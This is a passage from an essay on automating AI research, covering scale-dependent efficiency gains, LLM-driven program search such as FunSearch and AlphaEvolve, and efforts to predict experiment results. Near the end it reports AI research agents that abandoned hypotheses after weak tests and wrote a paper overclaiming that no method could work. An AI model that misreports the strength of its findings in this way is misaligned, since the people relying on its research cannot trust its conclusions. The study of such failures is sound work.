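
### Gains that depend on scale

The biggest worry for a designer who relies on small tests is that the best ideas may look unimpressive in them. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found evidence in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that this has happened. They started from an earlier estimate that better methods for training language models let a developer in 2023 match a 2012 result with 22,000 times less compute. They tried to find out which methods were responsible by removing them one at a time from a small model and measuring how much more compute it then needed.

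Most of the changes made little difference. Few improved efficiency as much as twofold, and together they improved it less than tenfold. Their effects also overlapped. Someone who tested each change alone and multiplied the gains would have expected a modern model to be 21.7 times as efficient as the older design the researchers compared it with, almost three times the measured figure of 7.9.

Much of the missing progress seems to come from two changes that help more as training runs get larger. One was the move from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. When Gundlach and colleagues trained both to a fairly high loss, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute. At a lower loss, which takes a bigger run, it needed 29 times less. Extrapolating these results to the largest training runs of 2023 gives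 a factor of about 350, even for transformers trained by the 2020 recipe. By their figures, the transformer's advantage roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute.

The other change corrected a mistake that small tests had helped cause. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues used scaling laws to work out how to divide extra compute between a larger model and more training text, and recommended putting most of it into the model. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that the model and the text should grow at the same rate. Later researchers traced the error partly to the small size of Kaplan's models, and partly to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters and set up the start of training. The two recipes are about equally efficient at the sizes Kaplan tested, but Hoffmann's has a growing advantage at larger sizes. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that by 2023 the correction had increased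 efficiency by a factor of 3.7.

They can account for a total gain of 3,360 times, or about 11.7 doublings, and these two changes supply more than ten of those doublings. Their own evidence has the weakness they describe, because none of their models had more than 29 million parameters and the figures for 2023 come from extending curves far beyond anything they trained. The exact factors are sensitive to the slope of the LSTM curve, but when they varied the difference between the slopes by 25% in either direction, the two changes still made up most of the gain they could explain. They did not run experiments on training data, and their study stops in 2023.

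If they are right, small tests give fair results for most changes and badly underrate the few that matter most. A test could even reverse the order. Imagine a new design that is 20% less efficient than the old one in a small test, but whose relative efficiency doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, about as fast as the transformer's did:

| Compute, relative to the small test | Efficiency, relative to the old design |
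|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 12.8 |

A designer who ran only the small test would reject an idea that is almost 13 times better at full size. A second test at ten times the size would reveal the trend, but it would use ten times the compute. Gundlach and colleagues therefore advise researchers to examine how a gain changes with scale as well as how large it is. They add that a limit on compute would slow the discovery of new methods as well as their use.

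Trends can also reverse without warning. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 described a task called hindsight neglect, in which a model must judge whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had done worse at it as they got larger, so anyone extending that trend would have expected GPT-4 to do worse still, but it did very well.

### What it takes to trust a proxy

Researchers still need full training runs to find out where these shortcuts work. Pourchot and colleagues could judge shared weights only because somebody had already trained 423,000 networks, and *DataDecide* had to train its largest models on all 25 collections of text to find out how often the small ones gave the right result.

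Using a proxy can still save compute. Suppose a proxy test takes 1% of the compute of a full run and a designer has 1,000 candidates. Testing them all by proxy takes as much compute as ten full runs. If the designer uses another 20 full runs to check that the proxy ranks candidates correctly, and ten more to test the best candidates, the total is equivalent to 40 full runs instead of 1,000. But the 20 checking runs support using the proxy only for candidates similar in kind and size to the ones checked. A designer who moves on to a new kind of network, or to much larger ones, has to check again, and each full run of a larger network takes more compute.

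A proxy test therefore saves money only to the extent that full runs have shown it to be accurate. Researchers can check a proxy for CIFAR-10 image networks against many full runs, because these networks are small enough to train hundreds of thousands of them. A company about to train its largest language model yet has no full runs at that size, so the training run itself is the first real test of its extrapolation from smaller models.

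## 2023 to 2026: language models that propose and programs that test

Unlike Zoph and Le's controller, a large language model starts a search with a lot of knowledge, because its developers train it on huge amounts of text, including a lot of code. From 2023, researchers used such models to propose candidates in evolutionary searches. If Turing was right that an intelligent experimenter can do better than random mutation, these searches should need far fewer tests.

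Google DeepMind's FunSearch was the first system using a large language model to make a new discovery on a well-known open problem, as Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) reported in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. The problem is to find the largest cap set among the 6,561 (3⁸) points in eight dimensions whose coordinates are all 0, 1 or 2. A cap set is a collection of these points with no three in a line, where lines may wrap around the edges of the grid. A computer can check a proposed set quickly, but there are around 3¹⁶⁰⁰ possibilities, far too many to try them all.

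FunSearch doesn't propose sets of points directly. The researchers wrote a short program that builds a set one point at a time, always adding the point with the highest priority that doesn't complete a line. The language model writes only the function that assigns the priorities. The search then repeats four steps:

1. FunSearch picks two earlier functions from its store, favouring short ones with high scores. It labels the worse one version 0 and the better one version 1.
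2. The language model writes version 2.
3. FunSearch runs the program with the new function and counts the points in the resulting set. The count is the function's score.
4. If the program ran properly and the set is valid, the function goes into the store. Otherwise FunSearch discards it.

The best function produced a cap set of 512 points, more than anyone had found before. DeepMind's later system, AlphaEvolve, uses the same loop with stronger language models. It can edit whole files with hundreds of lines of code, while FunSearch wrote single functions of 10 to 20 lines (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaEvolve*).

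### What is left of the genetic algorithm

Most of the genetic algorithm survives in these systems:

| Part | Genetic algorithm | FunSearch and AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | Often a string of bits | The text of a program |
| Population | One group or several separate ones | A store of programs, divided into separate groups |
| Mutation | Random changes | Edits by a language model that has the program in front of it |
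| Recombination | Cutting and joining two parents | A new program by a language model that has seen several old ones |
| Fitness function | Runs and scores every candidate | The same |
| Selection | Favours high scorers | The same |

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a study that used AlphaEvolve, still uses the vocabulary of genetic algorithms. The language model "mutates" programs, and the user normally supplies the "fitness function". FunSearch keeps its programs in separate groups called islands, an idea that also comes from genetic algorithms. Every four hours it empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with a copy of a top program from one of the remaining islands, so that one poor line of development can't take over the search.

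The main change is in how the system makes new candidates. A random change to a program's text usually stops the program from running, so researchers who evolved programs before 2023 had to design a set of permitted changes by hand for each kind of problem. This was difficult and limited what the search could find. A language model has learned common patterns from code that people wrote, so many of its edits at least make sense.

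AlphaEvolve's work on matrix multiplication shows how substantial a language model's edits can be. Applying Strassen's seven-multiplication method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications for 4 × 4 matrices. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers. It did this by rewriting a standard program that searches for such methods through gradual numerical adjustment. One of its additions was a penalty that pushes the numbers towards whole and half values, because the final method has to be exact. Random mutation would almost never produce a change like that. The idea wasn't entirely the language model's own, because the researchers had instructed it to look for solutions close to whole numbers.

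The improved program came from 15 successive edits, while AlphaEvolve typically needs thousands of proposals. Most proposals therefore did not lead to the result, and only running them showed which to keep. Once the search had found the method, ordinary algebra could prove it correct, as with Strassen's method.

A language model can also help decide which programs aren't worth testing. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) describes an open-source system from the company Sakana AI that compares each new program with earlier ones before running it. If a numerical measure finds the code more than 95% similar to an existing program, a language model judges whether the difference matters, and the system rejects the new program if it doesn't. In an experiment on one problem, the numerical comparison saved many tests, and adding the language model's judgement helped only slightly.

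### From a million tests to 150

FunSearch's results took about a million proposed programs. The 512-point cap set was especially hard to find, and only four of 140 runs succeeded. By contrast, Novikov and colleagues write that thousands of proposals are enough for AlphaEvolve.

Better language models probably account for some of the drop from a million to thousands. FunSearch used a fast, fairly weak model, and its developers found that the exact choice of model made little difference. AlphaEvolve did better with stronger models and worse when the researchers restricted it to a small one. But AlphaEvolve also gives the model much more information and lets it change more of the program, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of better models alone.

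AlphaEvolve can also use much longer tests. FunSearch needed tests that took no more than 20 minutes on one processor, while AlphaEvolve can spend around 100 hours of computing on each candidate. That is 300 times as much computing per test, which would roughly cancel out a 300-fold reduction in the number of tests, so the better proposer may not reduce the total computing a search needs. It does make searches possible when each test takes too much computing to run a million times.

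The number of programs tested can also greatly understate the amount of testing. For many mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve evolved programs that themselves search for solutions. Each program received the best solution so far and a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve it. A program could try a huge number of possibilities in that time, so the language model's few thousand proposals guided a much larger search by ordinary trial and error.

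The nearest thing to a comparison on the same problem uses circles. The task is to fit 26 circles of any size into a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that their radii add up to as much as possible. The best known total before AlphaEvolve was 2.634. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, later tried ShinkaEvolve and two much simpler methods on the same task, spending $20 on each:

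| Method | Programs tested | Total of radii |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Unpublished, typically thousands | 2.63586 |
| ShinkaEvolve, with expert advice | 150 | 2.63598 |
| ShinkaEvolve, little advice | About 500 to 800 | 2.63598 |
| Independent samples | Up to 2,000 | 2.632 |
| Samples with earlier examples | Up to 1,200 | 2.63590 |

ShinkaEvolve used only 150 tests, but its instructions contained a lot of help. They gave the best known total, suggested circles of different sizes, advised placing some at the corners and edges, and named a suitable piece of optimisation software. All three of Gideoni and colleagues' runs with these instructions reached ShinkaEvolve's published total, compared with one of three runs whose instructions did little more than state the task. Six runs are too few to be sure of the difference, because a split this favourable to the expert advice would happen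 one time in five even if the advice had no effect. The difference is plausible, though, because expert advice reduces the number of tests in the same way that noticing the perfect squares did in Turing's number puzzle. Here, people had noticed the useful patterns before the search began.

When Gideoni and colleagues gave ShinkaEvolve's instructions to the two simpler methods, both did slightly worse than without them. The researchers suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the instructions to correct mistakes that their own system tended to make. If so, the instructions drew on the results of some earlier tests, which the figure of 150 doesn't include.

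### Learning from the record of a failure

A test can convey far more than a score, and a language model can use the rest. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, present a method for improving the written instructions that people give to language models. GEPA combines evolution with an analysis of what went wrong:

1. It picks one set of instructions and tries it on a few tasks, keeping a full record that includes the model's reasoning, its use of tools and any error messages.
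2. A language model examines the record, identifies which instructions caused the failures and writes a new version.
3. GEPA tries the new version on the same few tasks.
4. If the score improves, GEPA tests the new version on a larger set of tasks and adds it to the store.

One of the tasks was to answer questions that need facts from several documents. The original instructions for the second search were only to produce a query. GEPA's version included advice to look for what the first document had left out. For example, if the question is about the population of a whole region and the first document covers only a small parish, the next search should be for the wider region. This advice could have come from a record of the failed search, but not from a score of zero alone.

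Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with a standard form of reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights using only the scores. Reinforcement learning used 24,000 attempts at tasks. Across six tasks, GEPA did 6% better on average and needed up to 35 times fewer attempts, or fewer than 700 in the best case.

This is good evidence for Turing's view that a teacher should use language as well as rewards and punishments, but it doesn't show that GEPA could replace reinforcement learning in general. GEPA changes only the instructions, so it mostly helps a model use abilities it already has, while training can change the model itself. The figure of 35 is also the largest saving, not the typical one. GEPA still scores every new version, because the language model's diagnosis may be wrong.

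The effect is even clearer when programs often fail completely. Gideoni and colleagues had language models write entire solutions to machine learning competitions, and almost none ran on the first attempt because the data contained too many small surprises, such as a category with only a few examples. To get usable candidates, they had to add a step in which the model repeatedly used the error messages from testing to correct its program.

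### Searches that barely evolve

To find out how much the evolutionary part contributes, Gideoni and colleagues used two simple methods that don't favor high-scoring parents. One asks a language model for many independent solutions to the same problem, tests them all and keeps the best. The other works in rounds. After each round, it picks a few programs that ran successfully, whatever their scores, and includes them with their results in the next request.

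They compared these methods with evolutionary systems that used the same budgets:

| Problems | Evolutionary system | Independent samples did as well or better | Samples with earlier examples did as well or better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine mathematical problems | ShinkaEvolve | 4 | 6 |
| Ten optimisation contests | ShinkaEvolve | 8 | 8 |
| Ten machine learning competitions | AIDE | 2 | 6 |

In these results, the elaborate systems had no clear advantage over the method that used earlier examples. Independent sampling did badly only in the machine learning competitions, where it helps to build on previous attempts. Simple methods also finish sooner, because a search that doesn't depend on its previous results can run many tests at once. On the mathematical problems, they took one to three hours, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve.

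The developers of the evolutionary systems found the opposite in their own experiments. Novikov and colleagues switched off evolution in AlphaEvolve by giving the language model the same starting program every time, and the results were clearly worse on both problems. Lange and colleagues found that ShinkaEvolve's way of choosing parents beat both repeated attempts from the starting program and always editing the best program so far. Always editing the best program worked well at first, but the results soon stopped improving.

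The size of the budget may explain part of the disagreement. One of the nine mathematical problems is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions. AlphaEvolve raised the record from 592 to 593. None of the $20 searches got beyond 438, so they are weak evidence of which method is best at the level where new records are possible. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem in their main comparison because each run was expensive. They expect their conclusion to hold for larger budgets, and cite later work by Tsoukalas and colleagues, who spent hundreds of dollars per experiment and found a very simple system competitive with AlphaEvolve at proving open theorems.

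*CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its evolutionary system beat ShinkaEvolve and another open-source system on six of nine problems with matched budgets. That may well be a real improvement, but comparing evolutionary systems with each other can't show whether they are better than repeated sampling.

Gideoni and colleagues got a much bigger gain by changing the problem they gave to the search. One of the nine problems is to find a mathematical function that makes a certain quantity as small as possible. The previous best value was 0.3523, and AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods all reached 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem to allow a wider class of functions and to avoid some rounding errors. ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods then reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large. None of the systems could have made this change, because each searches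 only among the solutions that its problem statement allows.

These comparisons weaken the case for elaborate selection, but not for testing. Independent sampling drops nearly everything a genetic algorithm does except scoring. It still involved testing up to 2,000 programs per problem, and the scores were needed to choose which one to keep.

### Improving Google's computers

AlphaEvolve has also improved the systems that Google uses to build AI, including the training of Gemini, the family of language models that AlphaEvolve itself runs on. Novikov and colleagues describe four cases:

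| What AlphaEvolve changed | How Google tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The rule that assigns jobs to machines in data centres | A simulator using records of past jobs | Recovered 0.7% of Google's computing resources |
| How a matrix multiplication program divides up its work | Timing it on real chips | 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's training time by 1% |
| The attention calculation in a transformer | Timing it and comparing its output with the original's | 32% faster |
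| An arithmetic circuit in a future chip | Checks that it still computes the same function | Removed unnecessary bits |

Two of these gains clearly held outside the original test. Google tried the job assignment rule on recent data that the search hadn't used, then introduced it throughout its data centres and measured the same benefit. For matrix multiplication, AlphaEvolve used half of the matrix sizes collected from real users, and the researchers kept the other half to check the result. Google now uses the new version to train Gemini. The search took days, compared with months for engineers working by hand.

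The chip improvement was less important than it sounds. Other design software, which Google uses at a later stage, found the same saving independently.

Google could test all four changes without training a new Gemini. The job assignment rule only ranks machines that can already run the job, and the matrix multiplication change only affects how the work is divided, so neither can produce a wrong answer. For the attention calculation, AlphaEvolve compared outputs on random inputs during the search, and experts later confirmed that the final version was correct for every input. Once a change is known to be correct, only its speed or efficiency still has to be measured. Timing a calculation that runs in a fraction of a second takes far less computing than training a language model to see whether it becomes more capable.

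That choice of target also limits the gain. If making the matrix multiplication program 23% faster cut training time by 1%, the program must have taken only about 5% of training time. Even an infinitely fast version would save no more than that 5%. AlphaEvolve would have to improve many other parts of the process to make training much faster, and some of those parts are harder to test.

### Improving the training itself

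Changing what a network learns requires training it. Lange and colleagues used ShinkaEvolve to try this on a mixture-of-experts model, a network divided into many small parts, called experts, of which only a few process each piece of text. Such a model can easily learn to overuse a few experts and rarely use the rest. Developers therefore add a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but too strong a penalty can make the model worse at predicting text.

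ShinkaEvolve searched for a better penalty. It tested each candidate by training a model on two billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model had 556 million parameters and 64 experts in each expert layer, eight of which processed each token. The score combined how well the model predicted text with how evenly it used its experts. Because training took a lot of computation, the search had only 30 rounds.

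Lange and colleagues don't say how long each test took. A rough calculation gives about 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations per model, which one modern GPU could do in one to a few hours. Thirty such tests would take a few days at most.

The search started from a penalty that several leading open models use and added a term that increases the use of any expert that has received almost no work. Lange and colleagues then trained models with 2.7 billion parameters on nearly 30 billion tokens, using the new penalty at three strengths, and it did better than the original at all three. Compared with the models in the search's tests, these had about five times as many parameters and were trained on 15 times as much text, so training them probably took around 70 times as much computing.

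This is the clearest example here of a small automatic search improving how a larger language model learns. The search took thirty tests, far fewer than the 12,800 networks that Zoph and Le's controller tried, but the ratio doesn't measure progress because the problems were so different. ShinkaEvolve had to find one good addition to a formula that already worked well. It's unknown whether the advantage continues in the largest models, which use many thousands of times as much computing as the 2.7-billion-parameter ones.

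### Designing agents with a noisy test

An AI system's scaffold, the instructions and code that control how it uses a language model, can be changed without any training. A scaffold might ask a model for three solutions, have it criticise each one and combine them. ShinkaEvolve designed a scaffold of this kind for AIME, an American mathematics competition, and Lange and colleagues reported that the scaffold did better than simple voting methods.

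Gideoni and colleagues found that the tests were too noisy. A year of AIME has 30 questions, and a language model may answer the same question correctly one time and incorrectly the next. ShinkaEvolve had tried each scaffold on every question three times. Gideoni and colleagues estimated that reducing the standard deviation of the score to half a percentage point would take about 60 repetitions per question. With three repetitions, the standard deviation would be √20 times as large, or about 2.2 points.

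If 50 equally good scaffolds each take a test with that much noise, the highest score will be about five points too high on average. Scaffolds chosen on the 2024 questions scored more than ten points lower on the 2025 questions. A simple vote among several answers lost only about five points, probably because the 2025 questions were harder. The scaffolds' extra loss of about five points is roughly what we would expect from choosing a scaffold that got lucky.

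On the 2025 questions, every scaffold that the usual searches had chosen did worse than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer. A smarter proposer wouldn't have solved this, because the search may discard an excellent design after an unlucky test. Testing every scaffold 60 times would solve it, but it would cost 20 times as much, and a single test already costs $1 to $10.

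Gideoni and colleagues estimate that testing every scaffold briefly, then retesting only the best fifth, costs half as much as testing them all thoroughly. With this two-stage testing and a better way of comparing the scores, independent sampling found a scaffold about as good as a vote among ten answers. AlphaEvolve also tests in stages, giving harder cases to programs that pass the easy ones.

Some agents also rewrite the code that controls them, and Chen and colleagues include the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) among these. Such an agent could in principle speed up its own improvement, since a version that is better at programming may also make better edits. But the same problem with noise applies, because a worse version can get a lucky score and then make the next round of edits. Ord mentions another early example of partly automated AI research. In 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI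 researcher, had AI run experiments to improve AI systems step by step.

### Why a fast automatic test matters so much

Romera-Paredes and colleagues list three conditions under which FunSearch works best: an efficient test, a score that measures how much better one candidate is than another, and a small part of the program that can change while the rest stays fixed. All three reduce the computation needed to find an improvement.

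The test has to be fast because the search tries so many candidates. If each test takes a second, 1,000 tests take about 17 minutes on one machine, but 1,000 three-month training runs, run one after another, would take 250 years.

A detailed score lets the search build on partial success. A function that finds a cap set of 480 points scores higher than one that finds 450, so the search can keep it and try to improve it even if neither breaks the record. In 2023 Romera-Paredes and colleagues thought FunSearch was unsuited to proving theorems, because a proof is normally either right or wrong and the score doesn't measure how close a failed attempt came. Tsoukalas and colleagues' results from 2026 suggest that this limit was less strict than it looked, at least with better language models, because a search depends less on scoring partial proofs when the model often produces complete ones.

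Keeping most of the program fixed raises the share of proposals that work, since the language model has fewer chances to break something. But the search can't find improvements that require changing the fixed part.

A small test is also more useful if its results carry over to large problems, and in one of FunSearch's experiments they did. The task was to pack items of different sizes into as few bins as possible, deciding where to put each item as it arrives. FunSearch evolved its packing rule on small problems, and the researchers then tried it on larger ones. They measured how many more bins it used than a theoretical minimum:

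| Problems | Standard "best fit" rule | FunSearch's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Same size as in the search | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| Largest in the same collection | 4.94% | 2.47% |

The new rule reduced the excess by only 9% on small problems but by half on the largest. The reason is visible in the code. Best fit always puts an item in the fullest bin that has room, which often leaves a gap too small for any other item. FunSearch's rule does this only when the fit is very tight, and otherwise leaves a more useful space. Someone who understood this would have good reason to expect the rule to work on large problems too. Researchers rarely have such a clear explanation for why a change to a neural network helps, so they have to train larger networks to find out whether it still helps.

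People also have to create the test. The mathematicians in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used AlphaEvolve, spent many months working out which constraints and scoring rules would lead the system to valid solutions. Often they could specify what they wanted only after seeing what it did with an earlier version. A fast program can score thousands of candidates in an afternoon, but the search time should also include the time it took to find the right fitness function. AlphaEvolve can't yet take on problems that need experiments by hand. Chen and colleagues also note that even a perfect way of checking results wouldn't determine which results are worth looking for.

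## 2025 and 2026: predicting a result instead of running the experiment

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve run nearly every program that their language models write. A designer with good enough judgement could discard most of the bad candidates before testing them, so a larger share of its tests would succeed, even without faster tests or more machines. Human researchers try to do this when they choose which idea to work on. From 2025, several groups measured how well people and language models judge ideas this way by asking them to predict the results of real experiments.

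### Which of two ideas works better

Wen, Si and colleagues collected pairs of ideas from AI conference papers for *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025). Both ideas in a pair have the same goal, such as getting around a language model's safety rules, and the conference paper reports how well each did on several benchmarks. A language model reads descriptions of the two ideas, without the results, and predicts which one won on more benchmarks. In each of the 1,585 test pairs, at least one idea appeared after the models' training data ended, so no model could have memorised the answer.

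OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was right on only about 52% of the pairs, even with a tool that found and summarised related papers. After Wen and colleagues trained it on 6,000 older pairs, its accuracy rose to 77%. The same training raised the accuracy of an older model, GPT-3.5, only from 45% to about 54%. Wen and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1 benefited from reasoning better and knowing more recent research.

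The 52% is hard to interpret because Wen and colleagues asked each question twice, with the ideas in the opposite order the second time, and counted an answer as wrong if it changed. A model that guessed at random each time would score only 25%. GPT-4.1 may therefore have had some ability to predict results before the extra training, but also have been influenced by the order of the ideas.

The 77% could also be misleading. Researchers usually report that their own new idea won, so a model could score well just by spotting the newer idea. Wen and colleagues found about the same accuracy whether the newer or the older idea had won. They then tested 289 other shortcuts suggested by a language model, such as preferring the more specialised idea. Accuracy averaged 81% on pairs where a shortcut pointed to the right answer and 68.5% on the rest. The system seems to rely on such features to some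 extent, but they don't explain most of its success.

Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 researchers who work on language models. Five of them judged each of 45 difficult pairs, taking about nine minutes per pair. The majority vote was right on 22 pairs, no better than guessing, while the trained system was right on 29. The most accurate researcher on each topic, chosen with hindsight, would have given 27. So the system's lead over the majority could be partly luck, and its lead over the best researchers is too small to mean much.

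The researchers did poorly, and they agreed with one another only slightly more often than they would have by chance. Each of them agreed with the group's majority 75% of the time, while five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority 69% of the time.

### Ideas before and after somebody tried them

People who rate ideas by reading them can also make systematic mistakes. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, randomly assigned one idea each to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours carrying it out and writing a short paper. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. Nearly all the ideas were new ways of prompting language models. Reviewers had scored the ideas on paper in an earlier study. Now 58 reviewers scored the finished projects without knowing who or what had thought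 of them. These are the average scores out of ten:

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Reviewers rated the AI's ideas higher than the human ideas on every measure before the experiments and lower on every measure afterward. With only 43 projects, the final difference between the two groups could be chance. But the AI ideas' scores fell further than the human ideas' scores, by too much to be chance. Stricter reviewing in general wouldn't explain this, because the human ideas went through the same reviewing.

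Judging by the reviewers' comments, one reason is that people who only read an idea tended to assume the method would work and consider how exciting that would be, while those who saw the results noticed that it barely beat a simple alternative or took too much computing. Six of the AI's ideas had also impressed readers by proposing studies with human participants, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. Leaving those ideas out didn't change the conclusion.

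Si and colleagues found that most scores given before the experiments correlated only weakly with those given afterwards. Among the AI's ideas, those that readers rated more exciting beforehand tended to be rated less exciting afterwards. A laboratory that chose projects by the early ratings would have gained little and might have favoured the wrong group of ideas. Newer models than Claude 3.5 Sonnet may have better ideas, but that wouldn't make readers better at judging them.

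Wen and colleagues tested their trained system on 33 pairs from the same collection of ideas, each consisting of a new idea and an existing method. It was right on 21 of them, or 64%. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve, and always choosing the existing method might also have done well. A larger sample would take a lot of skilled work, since the 43 projects alone took about 4,400 hours.

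### Predicting the score of a program

A finished program contains much more detail than a description of an idea, so its result might be easier to predict. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed language models two programs for the same machine learning competition and asked which would score higher. They used 18,438 pairs drawn from 895 programs that AI agents had written for 26 competitions. A single run in these competitions can take up to nine hours.

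| How to pick the winner | Right |
|---|---|
| Guess | 50.0% |
| Choose the more complex program | 50.8% |
| Ask GPT-5.1 | 58.8% |
| Ask DeepSeek-V3.2, which reasons before answering | 61.5% |
| Run both programs on data set aside for checking | 72.2% |

Even running the programs gives the right answer less than three-quarters of the time, because a program that wins on the data an agent has set aside may lose on the competition's final test. DeepSeek's predictions improved on guessing by about half as much as running the programs did, and they took seconds instead of hours.

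The predictions still relied on a small measurement. For each competition, a language model wrote a short program to summarise the data, ran it and described the results in words. A person checked that the program had run properly. In one experiment, DeepSeek was right 56.7% of the time when it saw only the code and 61.3% when it also saw the description. With a description of the wrong data, it was right 56.8% of the time. The useful information was therefore how well the code suited the data, which can't be judged from the code alone.

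Larger models weren't necessarily better at predicting results. In one family of models, accuracy improved little beyond 30 billion parameters, even at a trillion. Reasoning helped more. DeepSeek was right 55.9% of the time when it answered immediately, and about five percentage points more often when it reasoned first.

Zheng and colleagues built these predictions into an agent called ForeAgent. At each step that tries to improve a program, it writes ten candidates, compares them by prediction, and runs only the most promising one. It acts on a comparison only if the model's reported confidence is at least 70%. Across five competitions, ForeAgent took about a sixth as long as AIDE, the agent it was built on, to reach its best results. On average, it also did 6% better on a measure of how many human contestants it beat.

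*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) notes that this approach can misdirect the search when a prediction is wrong. The paper's alternative learns from 5,000 pairs of programs whose scores came from real runs, and estimates the probability that each program would win. The paper also notes that such a prediction can use only the information in the task and the code, which limits how accurate it can be.

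Other predictors learn from finished experiments too. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains fairly small models on public leaderboard results. *MLE-World* (2026) predicts a program's output from its code and from facts about the data, the available software and the time limit. These are surrogate models, like the formulas engineers fitted to turbine blades, except that they take text as input instead of a list of measurements.

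### What these accuracies are worth

Suppose that one candidate in eight is an improvement. A designer puts eight candidates into a knockout tournament, uses prediction to decide each match, and tests only the winner. If the predictor's accuracy is the same whenever an improvement meets a failure, and its mistakes in different matches are independent, the hit rates are:

| Accuracy of the predictor | Hit rate | Tests per improvement |
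|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 12.5% | 8 |
| 61.5% | 21% | 4.7 |
| 77% | 37% | 2.7 |
| 100% | 66% | 1.5 |

Even a perfect predictor needs more than one test on average here, because about a third of the tournaments contain no improvement. Seven predictions at 77% accuracy remove two-thirds of the tests, and at 61.5% they remove about two-fifths. Real savings would probably be smaller, since a predictor that overrates some kind of design will tend to overrate it in every match.

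ForeAgent's sixfold speedup is much larger than its accuracy would suggest, partly because its most confident predictions are more accurate than average. Measuring the time taken to reach a given score can also exaggerate a small advantage. If AIDE spends most of a long search on its last small gain, a slightly better search may reach the same score hours earlier. Five competitions, with three runs each, are too few to show how large a speedup to expect elsewhere.

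### When the tests themselves are weak

Picking a promising candidate helps only if the test can show that it is good. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect changes in the data reaching a certain kind of model.

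Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the language model and a separate allowance for experiments. Researchers who had worked on the original papers then reviewed the results as if they were conference submissions. They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents did all the engineering without help and ran hundreds of experiments. The original authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and much like their own early ideas. But the agents tested them on small, artificial or hand-picked data and dropped them when the results were disappointing. The agent working on changed data rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left, and then wrote a paper arguing that no such method could work. A reviewer called this conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents spent less than half of their $3,000.

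The formula for time per improvement assumes that a test always detects an improvement. If weak tests miss 70% of improvements, a designer with a hit rate of one in eight needs about 27 tests instead of eight to find one. That would outweigh the gain from a predictor with 77% accuracy. An agent that runs more experiments can therefore progress more slowly than one that runs fewer but better ones.

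An AI reviewer had pointed out many of the same problems in the agents' drafts. It never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and the agents responded mainly by adding caveats. The reviewer may have shown good judgement that the agents failed to use, but Kirgis and colleagues note that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the project's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They repeated the changed-data question with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw similar failures, although that agent found real data. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in AI research. The results are good evidence that some capable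 agents of mid-2026 designed poor tests for these two questions. They don't show how common such poor tests are, or whether they would slow research where an automatic score already exists.

### How much a better chooser can gain

In Luuk's model, the hit rate is *β* + (1 − *β*) × *r*, where *β* is the probability that a designer picks the best candidate instead of a random one, and *r* is the share of candidates in the pool that are improvements.

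If one of two candidates is better, *r* is one half. A predictor that is right 77% of the time then has a *β* of 0.54, and one that is right 61.5% of the time has a *β* of 0.23. The majority vote of the researchers in Wen and colleagues' study has a *β* of about zero.

A designer with *β* = 0.9 is far better than any of these. Since the model fixes the time per test, the ratio of two hit rates shows how much faster one designer finds its next improvement:

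| Share of improvements, *r* | Speed-up over *β* = 0.1 | Speed-up over random choice, *β* = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.8 | 9.1 |
| 0.01 | 8.3 | 90 |
| 0.001 | 8.9 | 900 |

The speed-up over a designer with *β* = 0.1 can never exceed nine, because that designer finds the best candidate one time in ten even when only one candidate in a million is any good. The speed-up over random choice, however, grows without limit as improvements get rarer. The limit of nine doesn't depend on how hard the task is, as Luuk says, but only because he keeps *β* fixed.

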